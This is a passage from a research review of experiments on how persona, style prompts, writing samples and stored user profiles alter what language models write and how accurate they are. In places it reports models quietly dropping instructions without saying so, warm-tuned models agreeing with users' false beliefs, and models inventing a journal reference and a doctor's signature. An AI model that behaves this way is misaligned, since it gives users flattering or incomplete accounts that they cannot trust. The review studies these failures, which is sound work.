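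How annoying this becomes depends on how common real conflicts are. If 10 of 100 prompts contained a conflict, GPT-4o's rates would produce questions on 9 or 10 of those and on about 36 of the other 90. Almost four out of five questions would be unnecessary, and a manager who saw them every day would probably stop reading them or turn the feature off.

The model could also write a draft and add a line about what it left out. He and colleagues rank this below asking, but a false alarm would take the user only a moment to read. This seems the better choice for a staff email that the manager will check before sending. The instruction added in ConInstruct required models to ask, so the experiment doesn't show whether an instruction to add a note would cause as many false alarms.

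Training may improve the balance. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trains a model on both ambiguous and clear queries, and measures the gap between how often it asks about each. Without the part of the reward that concerns the decision to ask, the model asked about far fewer of the ambiguous queries, and its questions failed about twice as often, for instance because it answered them itself.

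Newer models also ask more questions without being told to in some settings. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 received no instruction to ask questions but asked at least one in 52% of 100 sessions of long tasks. Both papers deal with missing or unclear information, though. A prompt with two contradictory instructions may look complete, because it answers every question the model might have, but it gives two different answers to one of them.

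### How closely these prompts resemble real ones

*Silent Arbitration* uses deliberately extreme personas, such as asking one assistant to be both a buyer and a seller. Real style settings are usually easier to combine. Milder conflicts would probably produce more compromises and less dominance, and they would be harder to detect. When He and colleagues found an ambiguous conflict, such as "150–200 words" against "brief", they had annotators rewrite it until the contradiction was indisputable. Many conflicts in personalised prompts are ambiguous in this way, so detection scores would probably be lower on those prompts.

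The problem also appears to affect real prompts and larger models. Yan, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Diagnosing Live Within-Policy Instruction Conflicts in LLM Agents with Witnessed Resolution Profiles*, searched six public system prompts for rules that could conflict within the same prompt. One prompt told a coding assistant to refactor (tidy up) inefficient code, but also not to modify code if the feature the user wanted already existed. Yan and colleagues wrote or found requests to which both rules applied, and gave them to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and MiniMax-M2.

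The models followed both rules in 35.4% of the 13,335 trials that could be scored, only the earlier rule in 17.7%, only the later one in 24.4%, and neither in 22.5%. The advantage of the earlier or later rule varied from prompt to prompt. The high share of trials that followed neither rule suggests that we shouldn't assume one rule wins every conflict. However, Yan and colleagues didn't test each rule alone, so some of the failures may come from rules that are hard to follow even without a conflict. They also used a judge model, which agreed with a human on 84.2% of labels.

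A product with many settings can create conflicts that are hard to predict from any single pair of instructions. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) randomly combined up to 20 instructions on format, length, wording and content. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 96% of instructions when they came one at a time and 60% when there were 20, while GPT-5-mini fell from 96% to 20%. In one reply, GPT-5-mini followed an instruction to write in JSON, which made four of the other seven instructions impossible to follow, and it didn't report that it had dropped them. A user who chooses a format from a menu is unlikely to expect that choice to remove a summary line and a heading.

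Anand and Chattaraj also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the combined instructions, grouping related ones and noting which should take priority where two conflicted. For prompts with 8 to 20 instructions, this raised the instruction-following rate by 11 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but made no reliable difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rewriting model, not the user, chose which instruction took priority. If a product did this without telling the user, the model would follow more of the instructions, but the user would know no more about the ones it didn't follow.

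The most realistic conflicts of equal rank may be those between a person's own preferences. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 541 cases in which stored memories about one user disagree and the request doesn't reveal which applies. A preference may hold in one situation but not in another, a habit may keep changing, or two sources may contradict each other. With all the relevant memories in the prompt, the five models recognised conflicts more reliably than they adjusted their confidence or responded with a question that would resolve them. Lee and colleagues found the same gap between recognition and action with opposed personas. The manager's "playful" could be such a memory, one that applies to the staff newsletter but not to a redundancy notice.

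## Experiments that add one persona or style instruction to a fixed task

A style instruction can change the content of a text even when no other instruction contradicts it. If the manager's style box contains only the word "warm", the model may add a promise of support to the staff email or leave out a figure, although the manager asked for neither. To measure these effects, researchers give a model the same task with and without a persona or style instruction and compare the replies. In most of these experiments, more than the style changed. The results differ on how much changes, partly because researchers measured different things.

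### The same request with and without a role

In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) started from logs of real conversations in which users gave a chatbot a role, such as cardiologist or data scientist. They wrote each request with and without the role, kept everything else identical, and left out tasks that made no sense without it. They added the same one to three constraints to both versions, choosing ones that a program can check, such as a number of sentences, a forbidden word or a fixed closing phrase. Eight models answered both versions and then continued the conversation for a few turns with a simulated user.

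A judge model, Qwen3.5-397B, scored other qualities from 1 to 5 with checklists based on the version without the role. "Expert depth" covers the priorities, trade-offs and exceptions that an expert would mention. The "support for details" score falls when a reply contains statistics, names or studies that nothing in the conversation supports.

| Model | Replies meeting all constraints, without a role | With a role | Change in expert depth | Change in support for details |
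|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9% | 52.4% | +0.99 | −0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.3% | 53.4% | +0.92 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 80.3% | 53.2% | +0.98 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5% | 55.6% | +0.96 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 58.3% | +0.39 | +0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% | 58.0% | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% | 60.1% | +0.53 | −0.08 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% | 58.9% | +0.05 | −0.04 |

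Adding a role lowered compliance with the constraints in every model, by 17 to 30 percentage points. The roles also made replies longer, which gave them more chances to break a rule, but length explains little of the decline. The odds of meeting a constraint with a role were 0.124 times the odds without one, and 0.127 times after adjusting for length.

Compliance fell most for constraints on the body of the text, such as length limits and required or forbidden words. Models followed rules about titles and section labels more reliably, perhaps because they only have to satisfy such a rule once. A manager who gives the assistant the role of an employment lawyer and asks for three sentences without legal terms may run into this problem, because the request combines a length limit with a list of forbidden words.

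In one case, the user wanted a regular expression (a search pattern for text) to find mentions of a 13th-month salary in German, and the added constraint banned commas from the response. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern. In the role of an analyst, it also introduced and explained the pattern and suggested a setting, using four commas in the process. It noted that the pattern contained no commas, as instructed. The user hadn't ruled out an explanation, and some users would have welcomed one, but the model wrongly applied the ban to the pattern alone instead of the whole response.

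The prompts in this experiment didn't specify whether the role or the constraints should take priority. The prompt in *PersonaFactory* contained such a ranking, which might explain why *PersonaFactory* found no measurable loss of compliance, although it tested general styles, not professional roles.

### More expertise, and perhaps more invention

The gains in expert depth could be large. One user wanted Python code for predicting sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. When the request included "as a data scientist", the reply added a method for handling rare cases and a warning that the usual fluid treatment can be dangerous for people with brain injuries. The depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2. The user would probably welcome the warning, but the four-word role instruction changed the medical content of the reply.

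Depth rose clearly in six of the eight models. Llama's small gain could be due to chance, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't improve at all. Sonnet had room to improve, since its score without a role (3.26) was about the same as those of Gemini 3 Flash and the largest Qwen model. Its score for complete and usable procedures fell from 4.05 to 3.82. The size of the gains also depends on the judge. For 200 pairs of replies from the largest Qwen model, the average gain in depth was 0.35 when the same model judged them, but only 0.05 when Claude Opus 4.8 did.

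Ji and colleagues also conclude that roles lead to more unsupported detail, but their scores support this only weakly. The largest drop was 0.12 points on the five-point scale, one model didn't change, and GPT-5.4 improved slightly. In the Qwen models, the difference disappeared after an adjustment for length. Side-by-side comparisons, reported for six models, give clearer evidence. In those models, the judge preferred the reply with the role on this criterion only 22% to 36% of the time.

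The effect is probably small and caused by longer replies. It still matters to users, who receive whatever the longer replies contain. In an extreme case, a model without a role declined to write a medical case study with references to images. Given the role of "medical researcher", it wrote one, and in a later turn it added a journal reference and a named doctor's signature, with nothing to support either. But nobody checked the details against outside sources, so the criterion doesn't measure falsehood.

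### Asking for one style and getting another

One might expect a plain style word such as "friendly" to have a narrower effect than a professional role, which usually implies some content. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*. They used 13 words that researchers often put in chatbot prompts, drawn from a survey of 125 papers on conversational agents: efficient, impartial, expert, helpful, outgoing, friendly, curious, polite, engaging, empathetic, professional, informative and caring.

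Eight models replied to opening messages from everyday conversations and from task-oriented chats. The neutral system prompt named only the topic, and the styled prompt added a sentence such as "Please be friendly in your response." Both gave the same target length, the average length of that model's unrestricted replies to the same message. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, then compared each styled reply with a neutral one and chose the reply that showed more of a given quality. It made this comparison on all 13 qualities for every style word.

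For Llama 3.1 8B in everyday conversations, Cho and colleagues had the judge choose the more professional reply in 500 pairs of one friendly and one neutral reply. If "friendly" had no effect on professionalism, the judge should choose the friendly reply about 250 times (50%). It chose the friendly reply 188 times (37.6%). A gap this large would be very unlikely if the judge were choosing at random, though the 500 pairs are not fully independent, because each neutral reply appears in five of them.

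This is one of the milder cases. In a later test with other messages, friendly replies won on professionalism only 9% of the time for Qwen3.5-27B and 16% of the time for Gemma 4 31B.

The judge couldn't declare a tie, so these percentages measure how consistently it detected a difference, however small. If friendly replies were always very slightly less professional, they would score 0%. Because the replies were matched for length, the experiment also can't show whether "friendly" makes them longer, a side effect users would notice. For the same reason, Cho and colleagues left out the words "concise", "detailed" and "short", although many users ask for these qualities.

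To decide which shifts count as side effects, Cho and colleagues compared them with the meanings of the words. They took each word's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the two embeddings in a pair were. Their score is:

S = |N − Z| × min(|N|, |Z|)

N is the distance of the result from 50%, divided by a typical distance for that model and type of conversation. Z is the similarity of the two words relative to the average pair, on a comparable scale. The score is zero unless N and Z have opposite signs and the result differs reliably from 50%. For "friendly" and "professional" in Llama 3.1 8B, N is −0.789 and Z is 1.467:

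S = |−0.789 − 1.467| × 0.789 ≈ 1.78

Asking for a friendlier reply made it less professional. The score counts this as a side effect because "friendly" and "professional" are closer in meaning than the average pair of words. In everyday conversations, this pair had the highest score among requests for a sociable style in six of the eight models. The score is based on the assumption that traits with similar meanings should increase together, but users don't necessarily expect that. Many people wouldn't be surprised that a friendlier reply sounds less professional.

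A broader count, which doesn't depend on this assumption, covers all 156 ordered pairs of a requested style and a different quality among the 13 words. On average, 59.1% of these pairs shifted by at least 10 points from 50%. That share ranged from 28.2% to 78.2% across models and types of conversation. Asking for one style therefore usually alters others, though not all of these shifts are unwelcome. Sociable styles such as "friendly" and "polite", for example, tended to increase one another.

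The effects also depend on which trait the prompt asks for. In everyday conversations, asking for "helpful" replies made them more outgoing, but asking for "outgoing" replies made them less helpful. A user who got good results from the first instruction could easily misjudge the second.

No human readers checked these judgments. GPT-5.5 rejudged the replies of five models and agreed with the first judge on 76% of comparisons. The percentages for each pair of qualities differed between the two judges by 3.4 points on average, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single judgment.

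### Four attempts to repair the side effects

Cho and colleagues then picked one strong side effect for each model in each type of conversation and tried to undo it in four ways. The table gives average changes in percentage points. "Affected quality" means the one that shifted unintentionally, and a positive figure means the remedy moved it in the desired direction.

| Remedy | How it works | Requested style | Affected quality |
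|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Names both qualities, as in "Please be friendly but professional" | −13.5 | +28.5 |
| Steering | Shifts the model's activations while it writes | −21.9 | +19.2 |
| Preference training | Trains the model to favour replies written with the two-quality prompt | −26.9 | +29.8 |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model to imitate those replies | −22.1 | +26.6 |

All four remedies weakened the requested style on average. The averages are not quite comparable, because prompting covers all eight models and the other remedies cover only the six with open weights. There were exceptions, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose replies in everyday conversations became more professional and more friendly when it received the prompt for both qualities.

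Some loss is reasonable with the prompting remedy, since "friendly but professional" asks for a compromise. The losses from training are harder to defend. When a user asked Qwen3.5-9B only for a friendly reply, preference training raised the reply's win rate with the judge on professionalism from 15% to 89%, but lowered its win rate on friendliness from 94% to 43%. The replies were then less friendly than if the user hadn't mentioned style at all.

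One message shows how such a repair can also change the content. A student says the teacher should allow more time for an assignment. The neutral reply from Qwen3.5-9B agrees and mentions the need for thorough research. The friendly reply also agrees, using exclamation marks, and says extra time would help the whole class. After preference training, the reply calls the deadline "firm", though nobody had said so, and advises the student to speak to the instructor about special circumstances. It sounds more professional partly because it no longer takes the student's side.

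### Expert personas and factual accuracy

A persona can also change whether an answer is right. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) uses personas of three lengths, from "You are a mathematician" to a description of about 150 tokens. It tests six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions whose answers a judge model scores out of 10.

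In the main comparison on MMLU, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest persona and 66.3% with the longest. On MT-Bench, long personas lowered the coding score by 0.65 points but raised the scores for extracting information by 0.65 and for science questions by 0.60. In one example, a model without a persona correctly calculated the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but with the mathematician persona it miscounted the outcomes and got the answer wrong.

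Hu and colleagues conclude that expert personas make models worse at recalling facts but improve their writing, tone and format. Their results for individual models only partly support the second claim. When the persona matched the task, writing scores fell in four of the five models and rose slightly in the other, though several of these differences were small compared with the margins of error.

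Their example of better writing also involves more than style. The task was to write an email asking a supervisor for feedback on a quarterly report. Without a persona, the draft asked for thoughts on the analysis and conclusions. With the writer persona, it had a subject line and a numbered list asking about the accuracy of the data, the style of presentation and the clarity of the conclusions. The judge raised the score from 7 to 9. The longer email is probably more useful, but it also asks for feedback on specific points that the user hadn't specified.

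Hu and colleagues trained an extra component, PRISM, that switches on persona-like behaviour only for requests where it seems to help. In Qwen2.5-7B, PRISM kept MMLU accuracy at 71.7%, the same as without a persona, and raised the average MT-Bench score from 7.56 to 7.76. The gains were small, but unlike a saved setting, PRISM does not apply one persona to every request.

The way Hu and colleagues measured accuracy may also explain part of the losses. For MMLU, they compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token instead of having the models write answers. With a persona, Llama 3.1 8B's score on social science fell from 77.3% to 21.8%. A model that had only lost access to its knowledge would be guessing and should score about 25%, so the persona may have disturbed the choice of letter instead.

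Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, had models write out their answers and found much less damage. They tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert personas improved performance or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert persona. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, but the personas in this one were much shorter, such as "You are an expert in math", and most of the questions were different. Together, the studies suggest that a matching expert persona sometimes lowers accuracy and that a long description is riskier than a short one. Both used models from early 2025 or before, with at most 72 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to current systems.

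### Names and favourite colours

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also asked which effects a persona ought to have. They propose that an expert persona should never do worse than no persona, that relevant attributes such as education should affect performance in the expected direction, and that irrelevant details should have no effect. For the last of these, they told models things like "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green". If M(p, T) is a model's score on task T with persona p, and ∅ means no persona, their measure is:

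robustness = the lowest value of M(p, T) − M(∅, T) over all the irrelevant personas

If irrelevant details have no effect, the result should be zero. It differed significantly from zero in 14% to 59% of the tasks, depending on the model, and the largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. Larger models weren't reliably better. In Llama 3.1 70B, favourite colours had a significant effect in 59% of the tasks.

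Because the measure takes the worst result from 12 names or six colours, it will pick up some chance variation. However, Luz de Araujo and colleagues also found a significant drop when they estimated the average effect of these personas across models and tasks. A user who gives an assistant a name and a few hobbies to make it more personable could therefore be making its answers worse.

They tried two remedies, separately and together. One was an instruction that irrelevant attributes shouldn't affect the quality of an answer. The other had the model answer without the persona, then revise the answer in character. The remedies helped models with at least 70 billion parameters but made smaller ones worse. The second would suit the staff email, since the manager could get the facts right in a plain draft before asking for warmth. But Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort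 Our Written Language*, had models revise essays that people had written in 2021, using human feedback on each essay, and found large changes in content and meaning, so the manager would still have to compare the two drafts.

### Why a style instruction changes the content

Ji and colleagues argue that a role changes what counts as a good answer. Someone who asks for feedback "like a professor" wants a professor's standards as well as the tone. On this view, the role is part of the task, so much of the change in content is legitimate. The sepsis example fits this view well, since a data scientist should know how to deal with rare cases. So does the finding in *Principled Personas* that performance rose by about 0.7 points with each level of education in the persona.

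This explanation doesn't cover every case. A favourite colour gives a model no reason to interpret a maths problem differently. The analyst role might justify explaining the search pattern, but not breaking an explicit ban on commas. *Mind Your Tone* (2026) reports that even the tone of the user's prompt can alter accuracy on questions with a single right answer.

The other explanation is bundling, where a style word leads the model to produce a set of wordings and content choices that tend to occur together. Friendly messages often include good wishes and offers of help, so a model trained on such messages may add these when a user asks only for a friendly tone.

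Cho and colleagues found this pattern when they compared replies from Gemma 4 E4B in detail. Its friendly replies added words like "wonderful", along with reassurance, offers of help and follow-up questions. The friendly reply added exclamation marks in 67% of the cases where the judge considered it less professional than the neutral reply, and in 29% of the other cases. Replies in an expert style added alternatives, exceptions and technical details, which made them seem less efficient.

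The expert style added the least content in tasks that left little room for it, such as answering questions about a passage or processing a given text. If the same is true of other styles, the manager would get fewer unrequested additions by asking the model to rewrite a finished paragraph than to write a new email about the redundancies.

These comparisons show which features occur together in the replies, but not why. Cho and colleagues examined only one model and two pairs of qualities in this way. Training text could plausibly explain why the features occur together, but they didn't look at that text or test the explanation in their experiment.

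In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to be warm, and their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warm models were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when users said they were sad. Bundling would explain this if people who write warmly also tend to agree with their readers. But a model might also reframe a sad user's message as a request for comfort, which would be harmful when the user needs correct medical information. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes that warmth itself is the cause. It compares prompts that increase warmth in steps with prompts that limit warmth to emotional content or put accuracy first.

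Both explanations can be true, since a model presumably learns from text how a cardiologist approaches a problem, but they imply different results when a user wants only the tone. If a model adds content because it treats the role as part of the task, a clear instruction such as "use this role for tone only and keep every fact" should largely stop it. If the content is bundled with the style, some of it should still appear despite the instruction. The remedies in *Principled Personas* come close to testing this, and their success in the largest models suggests that those models can partly separate style from content when told to. But that experiment scored whether answers were correct, so it doesn't show whether unrequested content would disappear from an email.

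The staff email could provide another test. The gentle draft included a promise that employees could talk to the manager at any time that week. Suppose researchers add to the context box that the manager is away until the following Monday and that the personnel office will answer questions. The model should direct readers to the personnel office if it treats warmth as helping them, but it may repeat the promise if it has only learned that warm emails contain one. Any model can overlook a fact, so researchers would need many such cases, and a neutral version of each to show how often the model overlooks the fact without the word "warm".

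To test whether the bundles come from training text, researchers would have to control that text. They could train two copies of a small model on the same facts, written in friendly and neutral styles. Friendly texts would contain as many figures as neutral ones in the first copy's training data, but hardly any in the second's. If only the second copy dropped figures when asked to be friendly, the cause would have to be the link between style and content in its training data.

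## Studies of writing samples and stored user profiles

Most of the experiments so far named the style in an instruction, such as "friendly" or "as a data scientist". Users can also show a style by providing their own writing, and products can store it in a profile. The manager then doesn't have to describe how they write. But their old emails contain delivery dates, machine faults and colleagues' names as well as a tone, and the model has to work out which of these to copy.

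### Three ways to use a person's writing

The simplest method is to paste writing samples into the prompt. A product with years of emails can't include them all, so its software searches for a few. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a typical version in *Styles + Persona-plug = Customized LLMs*. The software scores each earlier text by the words it shares with the new request, then places the top four before the request, with an instruction to follow their patterns. It leaves the style instruction out of the search, because a word like "formal" could bring up texts that merely contain it. Because the search matches words, it favours texts on the same topic as the request, whether or not they are typical of the author's style.

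Choosing writing samples on the same topic as the requested text may be counterproductive. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), models imitated authors from five samples of their writing, and the results were scored with an authorship-verification test, which checks whether two texts share an author. For news articles, choosing samples on the same topic lowered the score from 96.4% to 92.0%, while a separate measure of style hardly changed. The score varied much more with the kind of writing. With ordinary samples, it was 68.1% for Reddit posts and 19.4% for blogs.

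Another method is to have a model summarise the samples into a profile first. The summary can also mix up style and content. Zhang (2024), in *Guided Profile Generation Improves Personalization with LLMs*, gives the example of someone who uses block capitals in tweets to emphasise actions and feelings. When GPT-3.5 had to describe this person's style, it described the emotions and the content but missed the capitals. Zhang's method adds a narrower question:

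1. The model reads the tweets and decides which feature is most distinctive: capitals, emoji, abbreviations or punctuation.
2. It writes a short profile, using that answer as a guide.
3. It rewrites a neutral tweet in the author's style, using the profile, the answer and the original tweets.

GhostWriter forbids topics in its style descriptions, whereas Zhang's question gives little reason to mention them.

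Zhang tested the method on 1,500 tweets and compared each result with the tweet the author had really written. The scores below are for ROUGE-1, which measures shared words on a scale from 0 to 1:

| What the model received | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| No information about the author | 0.334 |
| Earlier tweets | 0.352 |
| Earlier tweets and an ordinary profile | 0.360 |
| Earlier tweets, guided profile and answer | 0.366 |
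| Guided profile and answer, without the tweets | 0.359 |
| Guided profile only | 0.340 |

The differences are small, and GPT-3.5 is an old model. Still, the profile worked much better with the answer to the narrow question than without it. A product could store those two short texts instead of the tweets. It would lose little and keep most of the old topics out of the prompt.

A more recent approach is to subtract what any text on the subject would contain. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, had GPT-3.5 write a neutral answer to each request that a user had once answered. They then ran both texts through another model and averaged the differences in its activations:

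s = average of (activations for the user's text − activations for the neutral text)

Because both texts answer the same request, most of the topic should cancel out. Adding s to the activations while the model writes should then move the output towards the user's style. With Llama 2 7B, this raised a word-overlap score for scholarly titles from 0.109 to 0.137, while pasted samples lowered it to 0.092. Some content remains in s, though. If the manager mentions the coffee machine in every email and the neutral versions never do, s includes the coffee machine along with the manager's style.

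Song and colleagues train a small add-on, PsPLUG, on the same idea, but they include a style instruction in the training. A model first summarises the user's history, and the add-on converts the summary into a list of numbers that goes in front of the prompt. For each training request, the unmodified model writes a reply that follows the style instruction but knows nothing about the user. Training then compares this reply with what the user really wrote. The score of a text y is:

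r(y) = log p(y | request, style, user) − log p(y | request, style)

Training raises r for the user's text relative to r for the style-only reply. It doesn't change the language model, and all users share one add-on. When the model writes, a number α multiplies the user's part of the input. When α is 0, the persona has no effect, and values above 1 exaggerate it.

### When a style instruction meets a learned persona

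Song and colleagues tested all three approaches with four style instructions: warm and humorous, sharply critical, concise and formal, and reflective and elaborate. In one task, the model had to write a title for a scholarly abstract. These are the ROUGE-1 scores, which compare each result with the title the author had really used:

| Style instruction | No personalisation | Pasted samples | Summarised profile | PsPLUG |
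|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.426 | 0.459 | 0.415 | 0.463 |
| Warm | 0.248 | 0.259 | 0.365 | 0.476 |
| Critical | 0.304 | 0.312 | 0.302 | 0.441 |
| Concise | 0.441 | 0.464 | 0.458 | 0.465 |
| Elaborate | 0.206 | 0.217 | 0.285 | 0.346 |

The instruction to be warm largely displaced the author's wording when samples were pasted in, and the score fell by almost half. The score rose slightly with PsPLUG. "Concise" made little difference to any method, probably because titles are already short. "Elaborate" lowered every score because a title has no room for detailed examples.

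These scores don't show that PsPLUG satisfied both the instruction and the author. The authors weren't trying to be warm or funny when they wrote their titles, so a model that ignored the instruction would score best. The training may encourage the model to ignore it, because it favours the user's real text over a reply that follows the instruction.

Song and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 Pro and five people rate how well the outputs followed each style. PsPLUG received the highest ratings for all four styles, but the ratings covered only rewritten tweets, so nobody rated whether the titles written under the warm instruction were warm. On tweets, PsPLUG's ROUGE-1 score fell from 0.523 to 0.457 under the warm instruction, so the instruction seems to have partly overridden the persona.

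Another method trains a separate small set of weights on each user's texts. Song and colleagues left it out of the style tests because, they say, it fits the user's old style so closely that the model stops responding to conflicting instructions, but they give no figures. If they are right, a model trained on a manager's playful newsletters might write a playful email even when asked for a serious one. This would be less likely if the newsletters were pasted into the prompt instead.

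### Topics that leak into the output

A user's interests can affect a model's text even when they are irrelevant to it. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024), GPT-4o continued "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" with "eucalyptus leaves". A stored profile full of likes and hobbies gives a model many chances to make such associations.

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) measured how well an instruction can stop a model from revealing information in its prompt. They gave a model a secret word, such as "violin", told it not to mention the word or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the model then saw two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one written with a given word. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

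No story contained its secret word, but the topics and images often revealed it. One story written with "violin" described a slender stringed instrument and a bow. For Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the guesser was right 71% to 79% of the time. Without the instruction to keep the secret, it was right at least 97% of the time for three of these models. For Opus, the rate was 78% with or without the instruction.

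A stronger instruction to avoid all themes and images associated with the secret word made the models overcorrect. When the word was "patience", Opus wrote about a man who hurls a plate at a wall and drives too fast. For nearly all models, the guesser now picked the wrong story most of the time, so the secret word was still influencing the text.

GhostWriter's instruction to leave out anything in the style description resembles the first of these instructions. A check for the name "Mary" might find nothing even if the story had taken its setting from the same sample. However, a secret word is the focus of its prompt, while a writing sample contains many incidental topics. The experiment didn't test real writing samples, and the rates for them could be quite different.

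Leakage also depends on the task. Short jokes showed none, and in five-paragraph essays only Llama 4 clearly leaked. A staff email with fixed facts should leak less than a story because it leaves the model fewer choices. Putting the secret in the user's message instead of the system prompt increased leakage in all five models in the main comparison, to 94% for DeepSeek. This matters because users usually paste their writing samples into a message.

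### Tone that carries over and tone that disappears

There is weaker evidence that a source's tone leaks into the output. In the logs Blevins analysed, ChatGPT's replies echoed users' function words only slightly.

When a model rewrites a text, it often removes the original tone. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that rewrites of personal narratives had fewer contractions, fewer first-person references and longer words than the originals. In one of the more extreme cases, a school leaver describes a break-up in a long, breathless sentence. The rewrite corrects the spelling and divides the account into tidy clauses, including "We broke up on what I think were good terms."

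Essays also used more emotional language after Abdulhai and colleagues had models revise them. Positive language increased by 37% to 54% and negative language by 24% to 38%, and the increases were larger when the model had no human feedback. One revision of an essay on self-driving cars left out the cars' drawbacks.

These results suggest that a model's default style competes with the tone of the source. In the staff email, both would make the draft formal, so a formal draft wouldn't prove that the notice's tone had carried over. A chatty notice would be a better test, because any formality in the email would have to come from somewhere else.

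### When users contradict their profile

A stored profile can also be wrong. Koo, Kim and Lim (2026), in *I Know, but I Don’t Know!*, put facts about a user in the system prompt, such as a liking for dolls, and then had the user say the opposite. They sorted the replies into three types:

- Adhering: the model sticks to the profile, as in "I thought you liked dolls."
- Sycophantic: the model agrees with the user without mentioning the contradiction.
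- Wavering: the model avoids the issue or mixes the two claims.

Koo and colleagues publish the wavering rate and a score that combines the other two:

score = (1 + adhering share − sycophantic share) / 2

A score of 0 means that every reply was sycophantic, and 1 means that every reply adhered to the profile. For conversations with a single message, the scores correspond to roughly these shares:

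| Model | Adhering | Sycophantic | Wavering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 17% | 82% | 1.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 34% | 66% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 51% | 0.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 52% | 48% | 0.7% |

In longer conversations, the latest message had the most influence. In cases where Claude 3.5 Haiku had shown it could use the profile, it scored 0.81 when only earlier messages contradicted the profile, 0.60 when only the latest one did, and 0.39 when both did. All four models followed the profile more often when the user phrased the contradiction as a question, such as "You know I don't like playing with dolls at all, right?"

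"Sycophantic" is a harsh word for many of these replies. People's own judgment is usually a better guide to their tastes than a stored profile, and under OpenAI's newest rules, an explicit instruction also takes priority over an inferred preference. The prompt's wording was only that the model "can refer to" the profile, which did not require the model to defend it. A reply that adhered to the profile would annoy a manager who now wants serious emails.

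The best reply would probably accept the correction and ask whether to update the profile, but the prompt for single messages told models to avoid questions. The experiment therefore shows which source these older models followed, but not how often they would have asked if allowed.

### Preferences applied in the wrong situation

An assistant can have a user's preference right and still misapply it. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tests whether judge models notice such mistakes. In one example, a user refuses to see tribute bands. When the user asks about a restaurant for an anniversary, the assistant recommends the "original" branch and compares this to the user's rule for concerts. In another, a user with severe social anxiety needs private appointments and would prefer a female practitioner if possible. When she urgently needs a dermatologist, the assistant treats the practitioner's gender as the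 main criterion.

Several other benchmarks test for similar mistakes. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes questions unrelated to the user's stored interests, and *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether memories from one area of life turn up in another. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) checks whether a system repeats the same preference too often or uses one that the user has asked it to leave out.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) provides the clearest test. Each of its 1,227 pairs keeps the stored preference and the request the same and changes only the situation. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In the first situation, they have enough credit on their wristband for a hand-poured coffee. In the second, they can afford only coffee from the self-serve urn. A model succeeds if it uses the preference in the first situation, sets it aside in the second and gives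 a suitable answer in both.

Eight models did this twice, first by choosing from four ready-made replies and then by writing their own:

| Model | Succeeds when choosing | Succeeds when writing | Uses the preference in both situations when writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 5.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
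| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 12.7% | 81.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

Claude Opus 5 was the best at choosing from ready-made replies, but when it wrote its own, it nearly always used the preference. In the coffee example, it correctly chose the reply with the cheap coffee, but its own reply told the user to skip the urn and get coffee later at another shop. The ready-made replies may help by showing the model that it can set the preference aside.

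The two success rates aren't directly comparable, because the scoring differs. For the written replies, Lu and colleagues excluded pairs in which a model offered both options without choosing one, although some users would find such an answer useful. A judge model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored the rest. The preferences are also about things such as food, films and activities, so the results may not apply to tone.

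A stricter prompt, which explained that a true preference doesn't always apply, helped somewhat. GPT-6 Astra's success rate in writing rose from 17.9% to 26.8%. But when choosing replies, seven of the eight models also used the preference less often where it did apply.

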